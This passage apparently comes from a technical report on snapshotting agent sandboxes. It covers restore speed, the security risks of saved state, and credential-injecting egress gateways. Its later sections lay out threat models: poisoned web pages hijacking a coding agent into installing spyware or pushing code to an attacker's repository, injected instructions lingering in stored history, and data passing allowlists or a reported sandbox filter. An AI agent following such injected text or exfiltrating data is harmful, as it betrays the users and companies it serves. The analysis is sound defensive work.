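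Loading pages on demand almost eliminates the middle part of the formula, but it can make the last part very large. A 150 MB working set contains about 36,600 pages of 4 KiB each. Huang and colleagues put the time to read one page from a solid-state disk at about 60 microseconds, so reading all 36,600 one after another would take 2.2 seconds, longer than downloading the entire 2 GiB in one stream. From object storage, at 20 milliseconds per request, it would take 12 minutes. A platform that loads memory on demand from object storage therefore has to fetch large blocks instead of single pages.

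### Fetching the working set first

Ustiugov and colleagues found this problem in serverless functions, before hosted agents were common. They restored Firecracker microVMs from a fast local disk, loading pages on demand. A call to a restored function took ten to a hundred times as long as a call to one already in memory. Each function used only 8 to 99 MB (24 MB on average), but the pages were scattered through the snapshot in runs of two or three, so reading ahead on the disk helped little.

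They also found that a function used mostly the same pages on every call, even with different inputs. For seven of the ten functions, the overlap was more than 97%. Their system, REAP, therefore recorded which pages a function touched the first time it was restored and copied them into one compact file. On later restores, it read that file in a single operation and installed the pages before starting the function. This eliminated 97% of page faults and made cold starts 3.7 times faster on average than Firecracker's ordinary restore. The recording slowed down only the first call.

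In *AQUIFER*, Hu, Li and Yang (2026) examined snapshots of nine functions, each running in a microVM with 1.5 GiB of memory. On average, 82.8% of the pages contained only zeros, and 16 calls touched about 5.5% of all pages, or 84 MiB. The remaining pages held data that the functions never used.

The Aquifer system stores no zero pages, since the host can create a blank page faster than it can fetch one. It puts the frequently used pages in a pool of memory that several machines can read directly through CXL, a standard for attaching shared memory to servers. The unused pages go into the spare memory of other machines on the network. Before starting a microVM, Aquifer copies in the frequently used pages, and it fetches others only after a page fault.

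Aquifer was 2.2 times as fast as Firecracker loading pages on demand from the same network pool, but only 1.1 times as fast as a version of REAP adapted to that pool. Most of the improvement therefore came from fetching the working set in advance, which REAP had introduced five years earlier. REAP was faster for one video-conversion function, which reused many zero pages that REAP had loaded in advance and Aquifer hadn't. Hu and colleagues had to emulate the CXL hardware with memory attached to a second processor in the same server. An operator without shared-memory hardware would probably get most of the benefit by skipping the zero pages and fetching the working set first.

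Neither system's tests included agents, which are harder to predict than functions. A function does the same job on every call, while a coding agent may run tests before a pause and search the documentation after it. If half of the recorded 150 MB working set is wrong, the platform loads 75 MB that the session doesn't need. The session then has to fetch perhaps another 75 MB page by page, which adds 1.1 seconds at 60 microseconds a page. The guest kernel and the sandbox's helper programs should be more predictable, so recording is still likely to help, but probably by less than 3.7 times.

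### Many sessions from one golden snapshot

Sessions that start from one golden snapshot can share its memory through copy-on-write. The host makes a private copy of a page only when a session changes it, as it does with merged pages. Suppose the snapshot contains 500 MB of memory with Python and its libraries already loaded. If 100 sessions each change 60 MB, they need 6.5 GB in total, instead of 50 GB without sharing.

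In Google's hosted version of Agent Sandbox, a grouping rule determines whether a snapshot is used to restore one session or start many. Agent Sandbox's *Snapshots* recommends grouping snapshots by sandbox name, so that each sandbox can be restored only from its own snapshots. If the operator groups them by template instead, every new sandbox in the warm pool starts from one shared snapshot. A mistake in this setting could give new sandboxes a user's saved session, including its secrets.

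Huang and colleagues extended copy-on-write across machines. Their system, TrEnv-X, stores the snapshots in a shared memory pool and prepares a memory template for each program, which is a table of each page's location in the pool and is typically smaller than 1 MB. To start a program, TrEnv-X copies only the table. The program can then read pages directly from the pool, and gets a private copy of any page it changes. TrEnv-X also reuses the sandbox of a finished program after killing its processes and deleting the files it changed. It closes old network connections but keeps settings such as firewall rules, so a program that changes those settings needs a new network environment for proper isolation.

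TrEnv-X started agents in microVMs in 35–49% less time than E2B, which already used snapshots. With 200 agents on 20 processor cores, it also reduced peak memory use by 10–61%, largely because the microVMs shared one cached copy of common files. Letting several agents share a web browser cut the time taken by the slowest 1% of tasks by up to 58%. The researchers did this only for agents that handled no sensitive user data, and warned that cookies could leak between agents sharing a browser.

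How much space copy-on-write saves depends on how many pages a session changes, and the evidence on that conflicts. Huang and colleagues found that 24–90% of the pages a function used were never changed, but Hu and colleagues found that functions changed 99.1% of the frequently used pages. Some of the gap may arise because Huang and colleagues measured a container's processes after one call, while Hu and colleagues measured a whole microVM after 16 calls, which gave it more opportunities to change each page. If the higher figure is typical of agents, copy-on-write mainly saves space on pages that sessions rarely touch.

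The operator also has to decide what a golden snapshot should contain. Including every popular package makes each restore slower, but if too few are included, the agent has to load or install the rest. Sivaraman and colleagues built Readie to make this choice automatically. It measures each package's size in memory and load time, then uses about 15,000 past scripts to choose a set of snapshots that fits a storage limit. For each new script, it picks the snapshot with the lowest predicted total time to restore and load any missing packages. It can therefore choose a snapshot that lacks a small package the script needs over one that has it but also contains a large package the script doesn't need.

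With 15 GB of storage, Readie's 33 shared snapshots got sandboxes ready in 0.77 seconds on average. A single large image containing nearly all the packages, but no saved memory, took 4.9 seconds. For a separate set of scripts that the snapshots weren't planned for, the average rose to 1.86 seconds, and the slowest 5% took more than 7 seconds. On three agent benchmarks, Readie prepared sandboxes 9.1 times as fast as the benchmarks' own environments. Whole tasks finished only 1.3 times as fast, because most of the time went to running the code.

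Readie's approach has limits for agents that run many commands. In 31% of the sessions studied, the agent needed new packages after its first turn, by which point the platform had already chosen a snapshot. Some packages also change the behaviour of others as they load, so a script can run differently because its snapshot contains a package it doesn't use. Such packages have to stay out of shared snapshots.

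A returning session also needs its own changes, which a shared snapshot doesn't contain. If every host already has the golden snapshot, the platform can save and download only the differences. For a session that has changed 200 MB, the download takes 0.16 seconds at 10 gigabits a second, regardless of the golden snapshot's size. The platform must keep that golden snapshot for as long as any session depends on it.

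DeltaBox makes even heavier use of differences, for agents that try one approach, go back and try another. It keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process in memory and creates a new process from it. The new process shares unchanged pages with the frozen copy. Going back takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, far faster than any resume from storage, but this doesn't help with scale-to-zero because the frozen copy takes up memory on the host. If DeltaBox has removed the frozen copy, it restores the process from a saved file in 9.29 milliseconds, loading memory as needed.

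### Keeping recent snapshots on the host

Agent Substrate can store snapshots in Google's object storage or, according to Baeke, in any service that supports Amazon's S3 interface. Every worker can reach object storage, but it is slower than the host's own disk, so a platform can also keep recent snapshots on the host and fetch from object storage only when the host doesn't have the one it needs.

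In Readie's tests, Sivaraman and colleagues also gave each distinct set of packages its own snapshot, 279 GB in all. Sandboxes were ready in 0.54 seconds on average when all the snapshots were on the host, and in 2.3 seconds when only 8 GB of them were there and the rest were in object storage. The simulated object storage delivered 100 MB a second, which is slow for a large cloud, so the added delay could be smaller elsewhere.

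The local copy helps only if the session returns to the same host. With random placement, the chance of that is 1% in a fully shared pool of 100 hosts and 33% if the operator has divided tenants into groups with three hosts each, so grouping tenants for security can also make resumes faster. The platform can raise these chances by choosing the previous host whenever that host has room. It still has to upload every snapshot, because the local copy is lost if the host fails.

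### What a snapshot cannot bring back

The snapshot saves only the sandbox's end of an open network connection. While the sandbox sleeps, the server at the other end gets no replies and eventually closes the connection. The sandbox may also wake with a different network address. When the Python session next uses its database connection, it gets an error or waits until it times out. A well-written program then reconnects, but the database has cancelled any unfinished transaction.

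When the harness runs in the sandbox, it often has connections open for calls to the model. DeltaBox keeps these connections in a separate proxy, so saving and restoring the agent's process doesn't break them. Agent Substrate's egress gateway could do something similar, since all outgoing traffic passes through it. But a proxy can keep a connection open only for as long as the remote server allows. For a wait of several hours, it is safer to close the connection and have the other system send a new request when it finishes, which wakes the session.

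Timers inside a suspended sandbox don't run. If the agent schedules a job for two o'clock and the platform suspends the sandbox at one, the job won't run at two unless a scheduler outside the sandbox sends a request.

Time limits can also go wrong after a resume, because Linux programs can use several clocks. Suppose a program allows ten minutes for a download, and the platform suspends the sandbox for an hour after the first minute. If the program uses calendar time, the limit expires as soon as the sandbox resumes, but if it uses a clock that stopped with the sandbox, nine minutes remain. In a microVM, even the calendar clock may be an hour slow until the platform corrects it, and a program with the wrong time may reject a valid certificate or use an expired token.

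The outside world also changes while a session is paused, and *Safe to Resume?* points out that even the most complete snapshots don't include external state. If a colleague merges changes to the repository during the pause, the restored sandbox still has the old copy, so the agent has to check for changes before it continues. Several sessions started from one snapshot also begin with the same passwords and random numbers, which can make them insecure.

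An ordinary snapshot saves the host's memory but not the GPU's separate memory. NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint tool waits for the GPU to finish its current work, copies the GPU's memory into the program's ordinary memory, and releases the GPU. The platform can then save the program as usual. On resume, the tool copies the data back to a compatible GPU. Google introduced Pod Snapshots for its hosted Kubernetes in November 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes Brandon Royal of Google as saying that the feature supports GPU workloads and cuts their start-up from minutes to seconds. Google Cloud's *Save and restore Agent Sandbox on GKE environments with Pod snapshots* describes using the feature to pause a sandbox and move it to another machine.

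The amount of data is still a problem. An NVIDIA L4, one of the smaller data-centre GPUs, has 24 GB of memory. If that memory is full, uploading its contents at 10 gigabits a second takes about 19 seconds, and downloading them takes as long. If most of the data is a model's fixed weights, the platform can save time by discarding the weights at each suspend and reloading them from a copy on the host's disk.

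## What saved state does to security

Programmers normally assume that a program's memory exists in one copy and disappears when the program stops. But a snapshot may preserve that memory for months, and the platform can start many machines from it at once. Restoring it brings back any passwords, old software and intruder's programs it contains, along with the user's work.

### Repeated random numbers

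Programs use random numbers for encryption keys, login tokens and identifiers. To save time, many get one random seed from the kernel and compute a long sequence from it, instead of asking the kernel for each number. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so if a golden snapshot contains a generator that already has its seed, every session started from that snapshot produces the same numbers in the same order.

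Suppose an agent labels each order with a random ID so that the supplier can ignore accidental repeats. If two customers' sessions start from the same golden snapshot, they can generate the same ID, and the supplier then drops the second order as a duplicate. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker et al., 2021) lists this kind of failure among several. Random delays before a retry also stop working, because the copies all retry after the same delay and overload the server together.

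Saved state harms encryption most. AES-GCM, a common encryption method, uses a key and a number called a nonce to compute a stream of bits K. It then combines K with the message P by XOR to give C = P ⊕ K. If two sessions use the same key and nonce for different messages, K cancels out and C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂. An eavesdropper who can guess one message can then work out the other. Brooker and colleagues cite research from 2010 that used repeated virtual machine snapshots to attack TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic.

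A platform can fix the kernel's own random number generator. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a virtual machine generation identifier, a random 128-bit number that the hypervisor places in the guest's memory. The identifier changes when the machine starts from a snapshot, but not after an ordinary pause or a live move to another host. On a restore, Firecracker writes a new identifier and notifies the guest, and Linux kernels since version 5.18 then reseed their generator. Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* describes a short gap in which programs are already running but the kernel has not yet handled the notification. Since version 6.8, Linux also sends a notification when reseeding is finished, so a helper program in the guest can hold back requests until then.

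Reseeding the kernel's random number generator doesn't reseed the generators inside programs. Brooker and colleagues proposed letting a program mark memory that Linux would erase at each suspend. A library that found its seed erased would fetch a new one, and the check didn't measurably slow OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Firecracker has since added VMClock, a page of shared memory with a counter that changes before the guest's processors start. A library that reads the counter before generating each random number therefore has no period in which it could use an old seed. Linux supports the counter through patches that Itazuri (2026) submitted in January.

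This helps only if somebody has changed the library to check the counter. Chalios, who documented the feature for Firecracker, warns that identifiers, cached random numbers and cryptographic tokens will still repeat. For Lambda MicroVMs, AWS's *Working with snapshots* tells customers to use a patched version of OpenSSL. AWS also offers a hook, code that runs when each microVM starts, to replace any unique values left over from the image build.

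No random number generator can repair a value that a program drew before the snapshot and uses afterwards. Brooker and colleagues conclude that something outside the program has to stop it from acting until the program has replaced such values. It is simpler to create keys and identifiers only after the golden snapshot. Firecracker's guide also advises deleting the random seed file that Linux may have saved on disk.

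A restored gVisor sandbox gets a new Sentry, which acts as its kernel, so the random numbers that programs request from it should differ between copies. Google Cloud's *About GKE Pod snapshots* still tells customers to reset their programs' own random seeds. *Snapshot and Restore* (2024) describes the copies made by Cloud Hypervisor, which runs Agent Substrate's microVMs, as identical virtual machines. An operator who chooses these microVMs should test whether two new actors from the same template generate different keys.

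A session that wakes from its own snapshot is usually safe. Firecracker's guide allows this use as long as the original never runs again and only one copy resumes. Crash recovery can break that condition. If a worker dies after its session wakes and creates a key, the platform restores the same snapshot again, and the program may create the same key. Sessions recovered after a crash therefore need the same reseeding as sessions started from a golden snapshot.

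### Secrets in stored memory

A microVM's memory file contains every password its programs hold and every document the agent has open. It may also contain secrets that programs have finished using, because many programs don't erase memory before releasing it. gVisor's snapshots should contain less of this leftover data, since the Sentry tracks which memory is in use.

Agent Substrate keeps credentials out of the sandbox, which removes some of the most valuable secrets from the sandbox's snapshots. The snapshots can still contain the customer's data and any password a user pastes into the conversation. Firecracker can pass credentials and other data to a guest through a metadata service. Its snapshots leave out that service's data, but they include any copy that a program in the guest has made.

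Files contain secrets too. TanStack's *What a Snapshot Stores* describes a files-only design whose default filter leaves out installed JavaScript packages, the `.git` folder and the `.env` files where developers often keep passwords. The save fails if any remaining file is an executable or a link to another file. Under these rules, a coding agent would lose any commits it hadn't pushed and would have to exclude every program it had compiled.

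An operator should therefore assume that every snapshot contains secrets, and encrypt it. Firecracker leaves encryption to the operator. Usually the platform encrypts each snapshot with its own random data key, then encrypts that key with a master key that never leaves a key management service. To resume a session, the worker sends the encrypted data key to the service, which returns it decrypted. Lambda SnapStart is an AWS feature that starts functions from snapshots. AWS's *Security model for Lambda SnapStart* says that AWS encrypts these snapshots with its own key by default, and that customers can supply theirs instead.

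A separate master key for each tenant adds little protection if every host may use every key. An attacker who took over one host could then decrypt any snapshot, and a routing mistake could still load one tenant's memory for another. If the key service releases a tenant's keys only to workers assigned to that tenant, the same mistake gives the worker a snapshot it can't decrypt. This adds a network call to every resume, and no session can resume while the key service is down.

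Encryption also makes it harder to share a golden snapshot between tenants. If each tenant has its own key, 1,000 tenants would need 1,000 encrypted copies. The operator can instead encrypt the golden snapshot, which should contain nothing private, with a platform key, and encrypt each session's changes with the tenant's key.

Memory that is loaded on demand must be encrypted in separate blocks, so that the host can decrypt one block without the rest. Firecracker can pass page faults to another program on the host, which could decrypt each block as the guest needs it. Decrypting the whole file to the host's disk is simpler, but the decrypted copy must stay there until the session ends.

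### Access to snapshots, and deleting them

Encrypted snapshots still need access rules on the object store, because an attacker who can't read a snapshot may still be able to delete it. By default, Google's hosted service uses each Pod's own account to save and load snapshots. In the simplest set-up in Google Cloud's *Prepare for Pod snapshots*, that account can read and write everything in the storage bucket. Code in a Pod can normally use the Pod's account, so a hijacked agent might be able to download other tenants' memory.

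Google offers two remedies. The operator can restrict each account to its own folder, but a hijacked agent could still replace its own snapshots. Alternatively, a service account belonging to the platform can issue short-lived tokens for a single storage path, so the Pod's account needs no access to the bucket. The second option seems safer for agents, but the platform's account has full control of the bucket, so an attacker who could use that account could reach every snapshot.

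By default, kagent stores Agent Substrate's snapshots in one bucket, under a path that includes the agent's namespace and name. These paths isolate tenants only if the operator adds access rules for each tenant.

Deleting a snapshot from the bucket may leave copies on hosts and in backups. Many object stores also keep deleted files recoverable for a time. Google's instructions include turning this feature off for snapshots because it can greatly increase the storage bill. Turning it off also makes deletion final sooner.

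Destroying the master key makes all the encrypted copies unreadable at once, including forgotten ones. To delete one customer's data this way, the platform needs a separate master key for each customer. If users can ask it to delete a single conversation, it needs a master key for each session, because an old backup may include that session's encrypted data key along with the snapshot.

Destroying a key doesn't affect memory that a worker has already decrypted, so the operator also has to stop any running sessions and clear their hosts. Layerup, a vendor of AI agents, tells its customers that revoking a key "instantly and permanently" stops the agent from reading their data, but that can't be quite right for data already in the agent's memory. Key services usually delay destruction for some days in case somebody ordered it by mistake, but an operator can disable the key in the meantime.

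Automatic expiry limits how many old secrets accumulate. AWS deletes SnapStart snapshots that nobody has used for 14 days. This works well for functions because the customer still has the code they start from. But an agent's session may contain the only copy of a user's work, so the operator has to agree on an expiry period with its customers.

### Old clocks, permissions and software

A session saved on Friday and restored on Monday resumes with its state from Friday. Under gVisor, the calendar clock jumps to the current time on restore, according to Google Cloud. In a Firecracker microVM, the clock still reads Friday, so a certificate that expired on Saturday looks valid until something in the guest corrects the clock.

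VMClock solves this for guests that use it. According to the UAPI Group's *UAPI.13 VMClock*, the host keeps accurate time and publishes a formula in shared memory, so the guest doesn't have to contact a time server first. The guest computes the time as T₁ + P(C − C₁), where C is the current value of a processor counter, P is the length of one tick, and C₁ is the counter's value at a known time T₁.

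A saved session can still contain permissions that somebody has since withdrawn, and correcting its clock won't reveal this. If a company removes Alice's access to a repository on Saturday, her session on Monday still contains her token, her copy of the files and perhaps a record in the harness's memory that she may use them. The repository can reject the token if it checks with the service that issued it, but some services accept any signed token until it expires. The platform should therefore check Alice's rights outside the sandbox each time she sends a request. If she should no longer see the files either, the platform has to lock or delete the session.

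Changing a program's settings from outside after a restore is also unreliable. Programs often receive passwords and server addresses as environment variables and keep them in their own memory, where Google Cloud says gVisor can't reliably find and replace them. gVisor instead puts the new values in a file that the program has to read. Losing outside connections does improve security, because the program must log in again and the server can refuse an old password.

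Restoring a snapshot also restores old software. If the development server loaded a library before the suspend, the snapshot contains that version, and replacing the library on disk has no effect until the server restarts.

While a microVM session sleeps, the platform can patch the host's kernel and the program that runs the microVM. According to Firecracker's guide, newer versions can load snapshots made by older ones. The guest kernel is part of the saved memory, so replacing it means rebooting the guest and losing its running programs. An outdated guest kernel mainly endangers the tenant who uses it.

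With gVisor, a platform could in principle load an old session into a patched Sentry, but Google's hosted service requires the gVisor version to match the one in the snapshot. After an upgrade, the operator must either keep some hosts on the old version for suspended sessions or discard those sessions' memory. Keeping an old gVisor version is more dangerous than keeping an old guest kernel, because the Sentry is part of what isolates tenants from each other. Google Cloud doesn't support these snapshots for its microVMs, so switching to them doesn't solve the problem. For platforms that keep memory for weeks, this is a good reason to prefer Firecracker.

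Files-only snapshots avoid most of the problem. The resumed session starts new processes, which load the versions on disk, and the platform can run them on a patched kernel. Packages that the session installed stay at their old versions until the agent or the platform updates them.

Golden snapshots contain no user's work, so the platform can replace them. AWS does this periodically for SnapStart to apply security patches, and charges customers each time it reruns their start-up code. According to kagent's guide, a template in Agent Substrate can't be changed once created, so new software needs a new template. Sessions that already have their own memory snapshots would still resume with the old software.

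An age limit can close this gap. If the operator rebuilds the golden snapshot every week and discards each session's memory after seven days, no session runs from a golden snapshot more than 14 days old.

### Intruders who survive a suspend

Hostile text in a web page might get the coding agent to install a program that watches for passwords. In a throwaway sandbox, the program disappears when the task ends, but a full snapshot saves it, and it keeps running when the sandbox resumes. If the program exists only in memory, a search of the disk won't find it.

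Rebuilding the sandbox from a clean image removes the program and any changes to system files. The agent then has to clone the repository and install its packages again, and it loses any work it hadn't saved elsewhere.

Even a rebuild can bring the attack back if the intruder pushed a change to the repository, or if the hostile text is still in the conversation that the harness sends to the model. kagent, for example, stores the history of its standard agents in a small database on a durable volume so that conversations survive restarts, and any injected instructions in that history would survive with them.

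Saving only the files stops any program that was running in memory. But an intruder can leave code in those files that runs automatically, for instance in a shell's start-up file, a changed test package or a git hook, which is a script that git runs at each commit. TanStack's filter happens to block some of this code, because it leaves out the `.git` folder, where git normally keeps hooks, and rejects executable files. But a Python script can run without being marked as executable, so an intruder can still hide hostile code among the tests.

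The operator can also keep full snapshots but limit their age. With a limit of 24 hours, a user who returns from lunch can resume quickly with everything in place, and a program hidden in memory lasts at most a day. This helps more against long-term spying than against theft, because an intruder can copy a repository in minutes.

Google Cloud's *Manage snapshots* suggests keeping earlier snapshots so that a sandbox can return to a known good state. To choose the right snapshot, the operator has to know when the attack began. If the platform keeps seven daily snapshots and somebody discovers the intrusion after ten days, every snapshot may contain it. Keeping more snapshots improves the chance of recovery but leaves more old secrets in storage.

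For most coding agents whose harness runs outside the sandbox, files-only snapshots with regular rebuilds look like the best default. Agents that need their memory can keep it through short breaks, with an age limit on the saved copy.

### Tampering with snapshots

Anyone who can change a memory snapshot can change every program in it without breaking out of a sandbox. Firecracker treats snapshot files as trusted. Its CRC, a checksum that detects accidental damage, doesn't cover the memory and disk files. It covers the file that describes the processors and devices, but an attacker can alter that file and compute a new checksum. The forged file might also threaten the host, because Firecracker reads it outside the microVM.

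An altered golden snapshot is far worse than an altered session, because it could put the same hidden program into thousands of new sessions belonging to hundreds of customers. The usual defence is a digital signature. The service that builds the snapshot computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, and signs it with a private key that workers don't have. Each worker checks the data against the signed hash before using it.

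If the whole file has a single hash, the worker has to read all of it before starting, so it can't load memory on demand. The builder can instead hash each block and sign the list of hashes, which lets the worker check each block as it arrives. For 2 GiB of memory, a list of 32-byte hashes takes 16 MiB with 4 KiB blocks, but only 64 KiB with 1 MiB blocks.

The worker also has to protect the file after checking it. Firecracker uses the memory file directly as the guest's memory, and according to its guide, changing the file corrupts the guest. When many sessions share a golden snapshot, one write to the file could affect every session that hasn't yet made a private copy of the changed page. Only the program that downloads snapshots should be able to write to the file.

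A signature shows who built the snapshot, but not that its contents are safe. If the build installs a malicious package, the service signs that package along with everything else.

Session snapshots need a different check, because every worker creates them. If the platform encrypts them with a method that also detects changes, such as AES-GCM, nobody without the key can alter a snapshot unnoticed. An attacker without the key could still replace a snapshot with an older, genuine one, which would restore withdrawn permissions and old software. To prevent this, the control plane can record the hash of the latest snapshot, and workers can refuse any other. An attacker who controls a worker can still save a malicious snapshot of any session running there, and it will pass every check.

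The platform can also load a genuine snapshot for the wrong tenant. If the operator hasn't set a grouping rule, Google's service restores a Pod from the most recent snapshot with the same namespace and a matching configuration. A hostile customer who shares a namespace and a template with others could plant a program in their own session and wait for the others' sessions to start from a snapshot of it.

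Grouping snapshots by a tenant label prevents this if tenants can't set the label themselves. Storage permissions for each tenant add a second barrier, because a wrong match then causes an access error. A platform that starts new sessions from golden snapshots should also store the golden snapshots separately from session snapshots, in a location that only the build service can write to.

The table shows what each snapshot depth adds to these risks, for a coding agent whose repository is on a volume.

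| Risk | Volumes only | Volumes and file system | Volumes, file system and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated random numbers | Keys and identifiers saved in the repository | Also seed files and keys elsewhere on disk | Also generators in running programs |
| Secrets in storage | Tokens in the repository's settings | Also passwords and logs elsewhere on disk | Also everything in memory, possibly including released data |
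| Stale state | Old copy of the repository | Also old packages | Also old permissions, settings and loaded libraries; in a microVM, the old guest kernel and perhaps the wrong time |
| Lasting compromise | Git hooks and changed code | Also start-up scripts and changed packages | Also hostile programs that exist only in memory |
| Tampering | Changed code in the repository | Also changed programs and system files | Also control of every running process, and possibly an attack on the host |

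## Network access and credentials

Hostile code that enters a session through a tampered snapshot or a poisoned web page can do harm without leaving the sandbox. If the coding agent holds a token for its company's source code and can reach any address on the internet, a hijacked agent can download every repository the token opens and send the files to an attacker's server. Neither gVisor nor a microVM would prevent this, because the agent uses only its own token and connection.

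Posta (2026) argues in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* that operators should decide where the credential is during each call before considering sandboxes or network rules. Agent Substrate keeps the credential outside the sandbox and restricts where the agent can connect.

### No network by default

A new actor starts without network access. Agent Substrate blocks connections from outside, from other actors and to the control plane, and allows outgoing traffic only where an egress policy permits it.

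Blocking internal traffic matters as much as blocking external traffic. An actor that could reach its neighbours could attack their development servers, which often have no password because their developers expected only local connections. On many rented cloud machines, programs can also get the machine's own cloud credentials by requesting them from a fixed internal address.

Rules based on network addresses work badly when sessions move between workers. The Agent Sandbox project demonstrates rules based on each sandbox's identity instead. In the demo, two sandboxes run the same `git clone` command against github.com. The command succeeds in one and fails in the other until the operator adds a rule for the second sandbox's identity too.

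### One outgoing call

When Baeke's agent calls Claude for its next step, the client library requires an API key, so the sandbox contains a placeholder that Claude's servers would reject. Alibaba Cloud's *Configure credential injection for Agent Sandbox egress traffic* describes the same method on another platform, with `FAKE_AK` as the placeholder.

Normally the library would encrypt the request for Claude's servers, and no machine on the way could read or change it. But a proxy has to decrypt a request before it can add a key, as OpenFirma's *Inject credentials* explains. The egress gateway therefore impersonates Claude's server. It presents a certificate with that server's name, signed by its own certificate authority, a service whose signature other programs accept as proof that a certificate is genuine. The operator has set up the sandbox to accept the gateway's authority, so the library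 finds the certificate valid and encrypts the request for the gateway.

The gateway decrypts the request, identifies the actor that sent it, and checks the destination against that actor's policy. If the policy allows the call, the gateway replaces the placeholder with the real key from a secret store and opens a new encrypted connection to Claude. The gateway has to check the certificate on this connection itself, because the agent's library no longer can. It then receives the reply and encrypts it again for the sandbox.

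The real key stays out of the sandbox and its snapshots, and an attacker who copies the placeholder can't use it from another computer. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* makes the same point about its proxy tokens, which work only behind the trusted proxy.

The key can still leak if a service repeats it in a reply, for example on an error page that lists the request's headers. *Credentials & Connections*, a guide to the HTTP Egress Proxy gateway, describes removing the key from replies, but a simple search would miss a key the service encoded differently.

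### How the gateway recognises a session

A placeholder is weak proof of who is calling, because any program that learns it can use it. The gateway needs a workload identity, a name that the platform gives a running program and that the program can prove is its own. Agent Substrate uses SPIFFE, an open standard in which these names look like web addresses. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* gives the example `spiffe://demo.example.com/service/agent-service`.

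An identity service issues a certificate that links a program's name to a public key. Only a program with the matching private key can produce signatures that the public key verifies. When two programs connect, each presents its certificate and proves that it has the private key. This method, mutual TLS, needs no shared password.

The certificates are short-lived, so a stolen private key soon becomes useless. If a certificate lasts an hour and an attacker steals the key halfway through, the attacker can use it for only 30 minutes, even if nobody notices the theft. A session that wakes after its certificate has expired needs a new one.

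In ordinary Kubernetes, all copies of a program share one service account. *Announcing kagent 1.0 GA* points out that access rules and logs then can't distinguish one user's session from another's, and that an identity tied to a Pod can't follow a session to a different Pod. Agent Substrate therefore issues the certificate to the actor. It can also issue signed tokens that name the actor, and the gateway adds them to outgoing calls. Calls to cloud providers that accept these tokens need no stored key, but many other services accept only an ordinary key, which works for anyone who has it.

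The certificate identifies the session but not who is directing it, so hostile code in the sandbox can make calls under the session's name. A gateway can reduce the damage by granting only the rights that the user and the agent share, as in Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026). If Alice may change the repositories `shop` and `payroll`, but the agent may only read `shop`, the agent can only read `shop` when it works for her. The gateway turns these shared rights into a short-lived credential for the service the agent is calling.

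### Cloudflare's functions and GitHub's staged writes

In Cloudflare Sandboxes, the developer writes a short function for each destination. The function runs outside the sandbox and can include any check the developer programs. Cloudflare's example, which handles requests to an internal code server, copies the request's headers, adds the secret and sends the request on. It adds the secret to every request for that server, whether the request reads a file or deletes a repository, so a developer who copies the example unchanged protects the secret but doesn't limit its use.

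GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents as automated jobs on a repository, relies on configuration files instead. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a firewall that sends the agent's web traffic through a proxy, which allows only listed domains. A separate proxy holds the key for the model, and a third component holds the keys for outside tools. The agent can read GitHub data but can't change it. It places its proposed comments and pull requests in a buffer. After it exits, other jobs check them, remove secrets and publish what passes. One check uses an AI model to look for leaked secrets and malicious code.

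GitHub stages the agent's output because an agent without secrets can still do harm, for instance by flooding a project with pointless pull requests. The workflow's author can set a limit, such as three pull requests per run. Staging suits jobs that end, but in a conversation that lasts for days, the platform would have to process the buffer after each turn, or the user would never see a pull request.

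GitHub warns that the model proxy doesn't authenticate individual programs in the agent's container. A malicious package could therefore make model calls at the owner's expense, though it couldn't steal the key.

Some products keep only certain keys outside the sandbox. NVIDIA says its OpenShell sandbox adds the model's key at a router but supplies credentials for other services as environment variables inside the sandbox, where any program can read them.

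### A repository token with broad and narrow rights

Suppose a company has 200 private repositories, and a coding agent is fixing a test in one of them, `shop`. The simplest arrangement is to give the sandbox a token with full rights to all 200. An attacker who hijacks the agent can then copy the token and use it from anywhere until somebody revokes it. Storing the original in a vault makes the token harder to steal but no less dangerous once stolen, as *The end of credential sprawl for agents* (Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko, 2026) points out.

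If the operator moves the same token to the gateway, nobody can copy it. But when the hijacked agent requests `payroll` from GitHub, the gateway still adds the token, because the request comes from a genuine session to a permitted site. The attacker can do everything the token allows while they control the session, and may have time to copy or damage all 200 repositories.

Limiting the token to reading `shop` is the larger improvement, because the hijacked agent then can't open `payroll` or change any code. GitHub supports such tokens, and Zandi and colleagues describe a Vercel service that requests one when the agent needs it.

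The agent can still leak `shop`. The attacker can include their own GitHub token in the hostile text, and the agent can use it to push the company's code to the attacker's repository. The policy permits this because the traffic goes to github.com. To prevent it, the gateway has to discard any credential the sandbox supplies and allow only the addresses that belong to `shop`.

| Arrangement | Can an attacker copy the token? | Access to the other 199 repositories | Can the attacker change `shop`? | Can `shop` leave through GitHub? |
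|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad token in the sandbox | Yes | Read and change | Yes | Yes |
| Broad token at the gateway | No | Read and change, through the session | Yes | Yes |
| Read-only token for `shop` at the gateway | No | None | No | Yes, with the attacker's own token |
| The same, with address rules and no outside credentials | No | None | No | No |

In an example from Lens, the proxy adds a key only to GET requests, which normally fetch data, under one path. A DELETE request goes out without the key, and the service rejects it. This protects the service, but any data in the request has still left the sandbox, so the operator also needs a rule that stops unwanted requests from leaving.

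A rule that allowed only GET would break `git clone`, because git also uses POST, the usual method for sending data, when it downloads. The gateway can tell downloads from pushes by the address, which ends in `git-upload-pack` for a download and `git-receive-pack` for a push. GitHub's GraphQL interface is harder to control because it uses POST to a single address for both reads and changes, so the token's permissions have to limit what the agent can do. For tools that agents call through a gateway, Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes a simpler control, which lets an operator allow or refuse each tool by name and by whether it is read-only.

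An agent with read-only access can't deliver its fix. GitHub's buffer is one solution. The company can also let the agent push to a separate branch and require a person to review the change before it reaches the main code.

### What gets past an allowlist

An allowlist of host names limits which sites an agent can send data to, but not which accounts on those sites. Many large sites use the same host name for every customer. If a company lets its agent use a cloud provider's file storage, an attacker may be able to open an account there and receive files through the permitted host name.

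A permitted server can also pass data on. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported in October that researchers had found a way for code in Vercel Sandbox to get data past its network filter through an approved server, and that Vercel had told them it needed time to find a fix.

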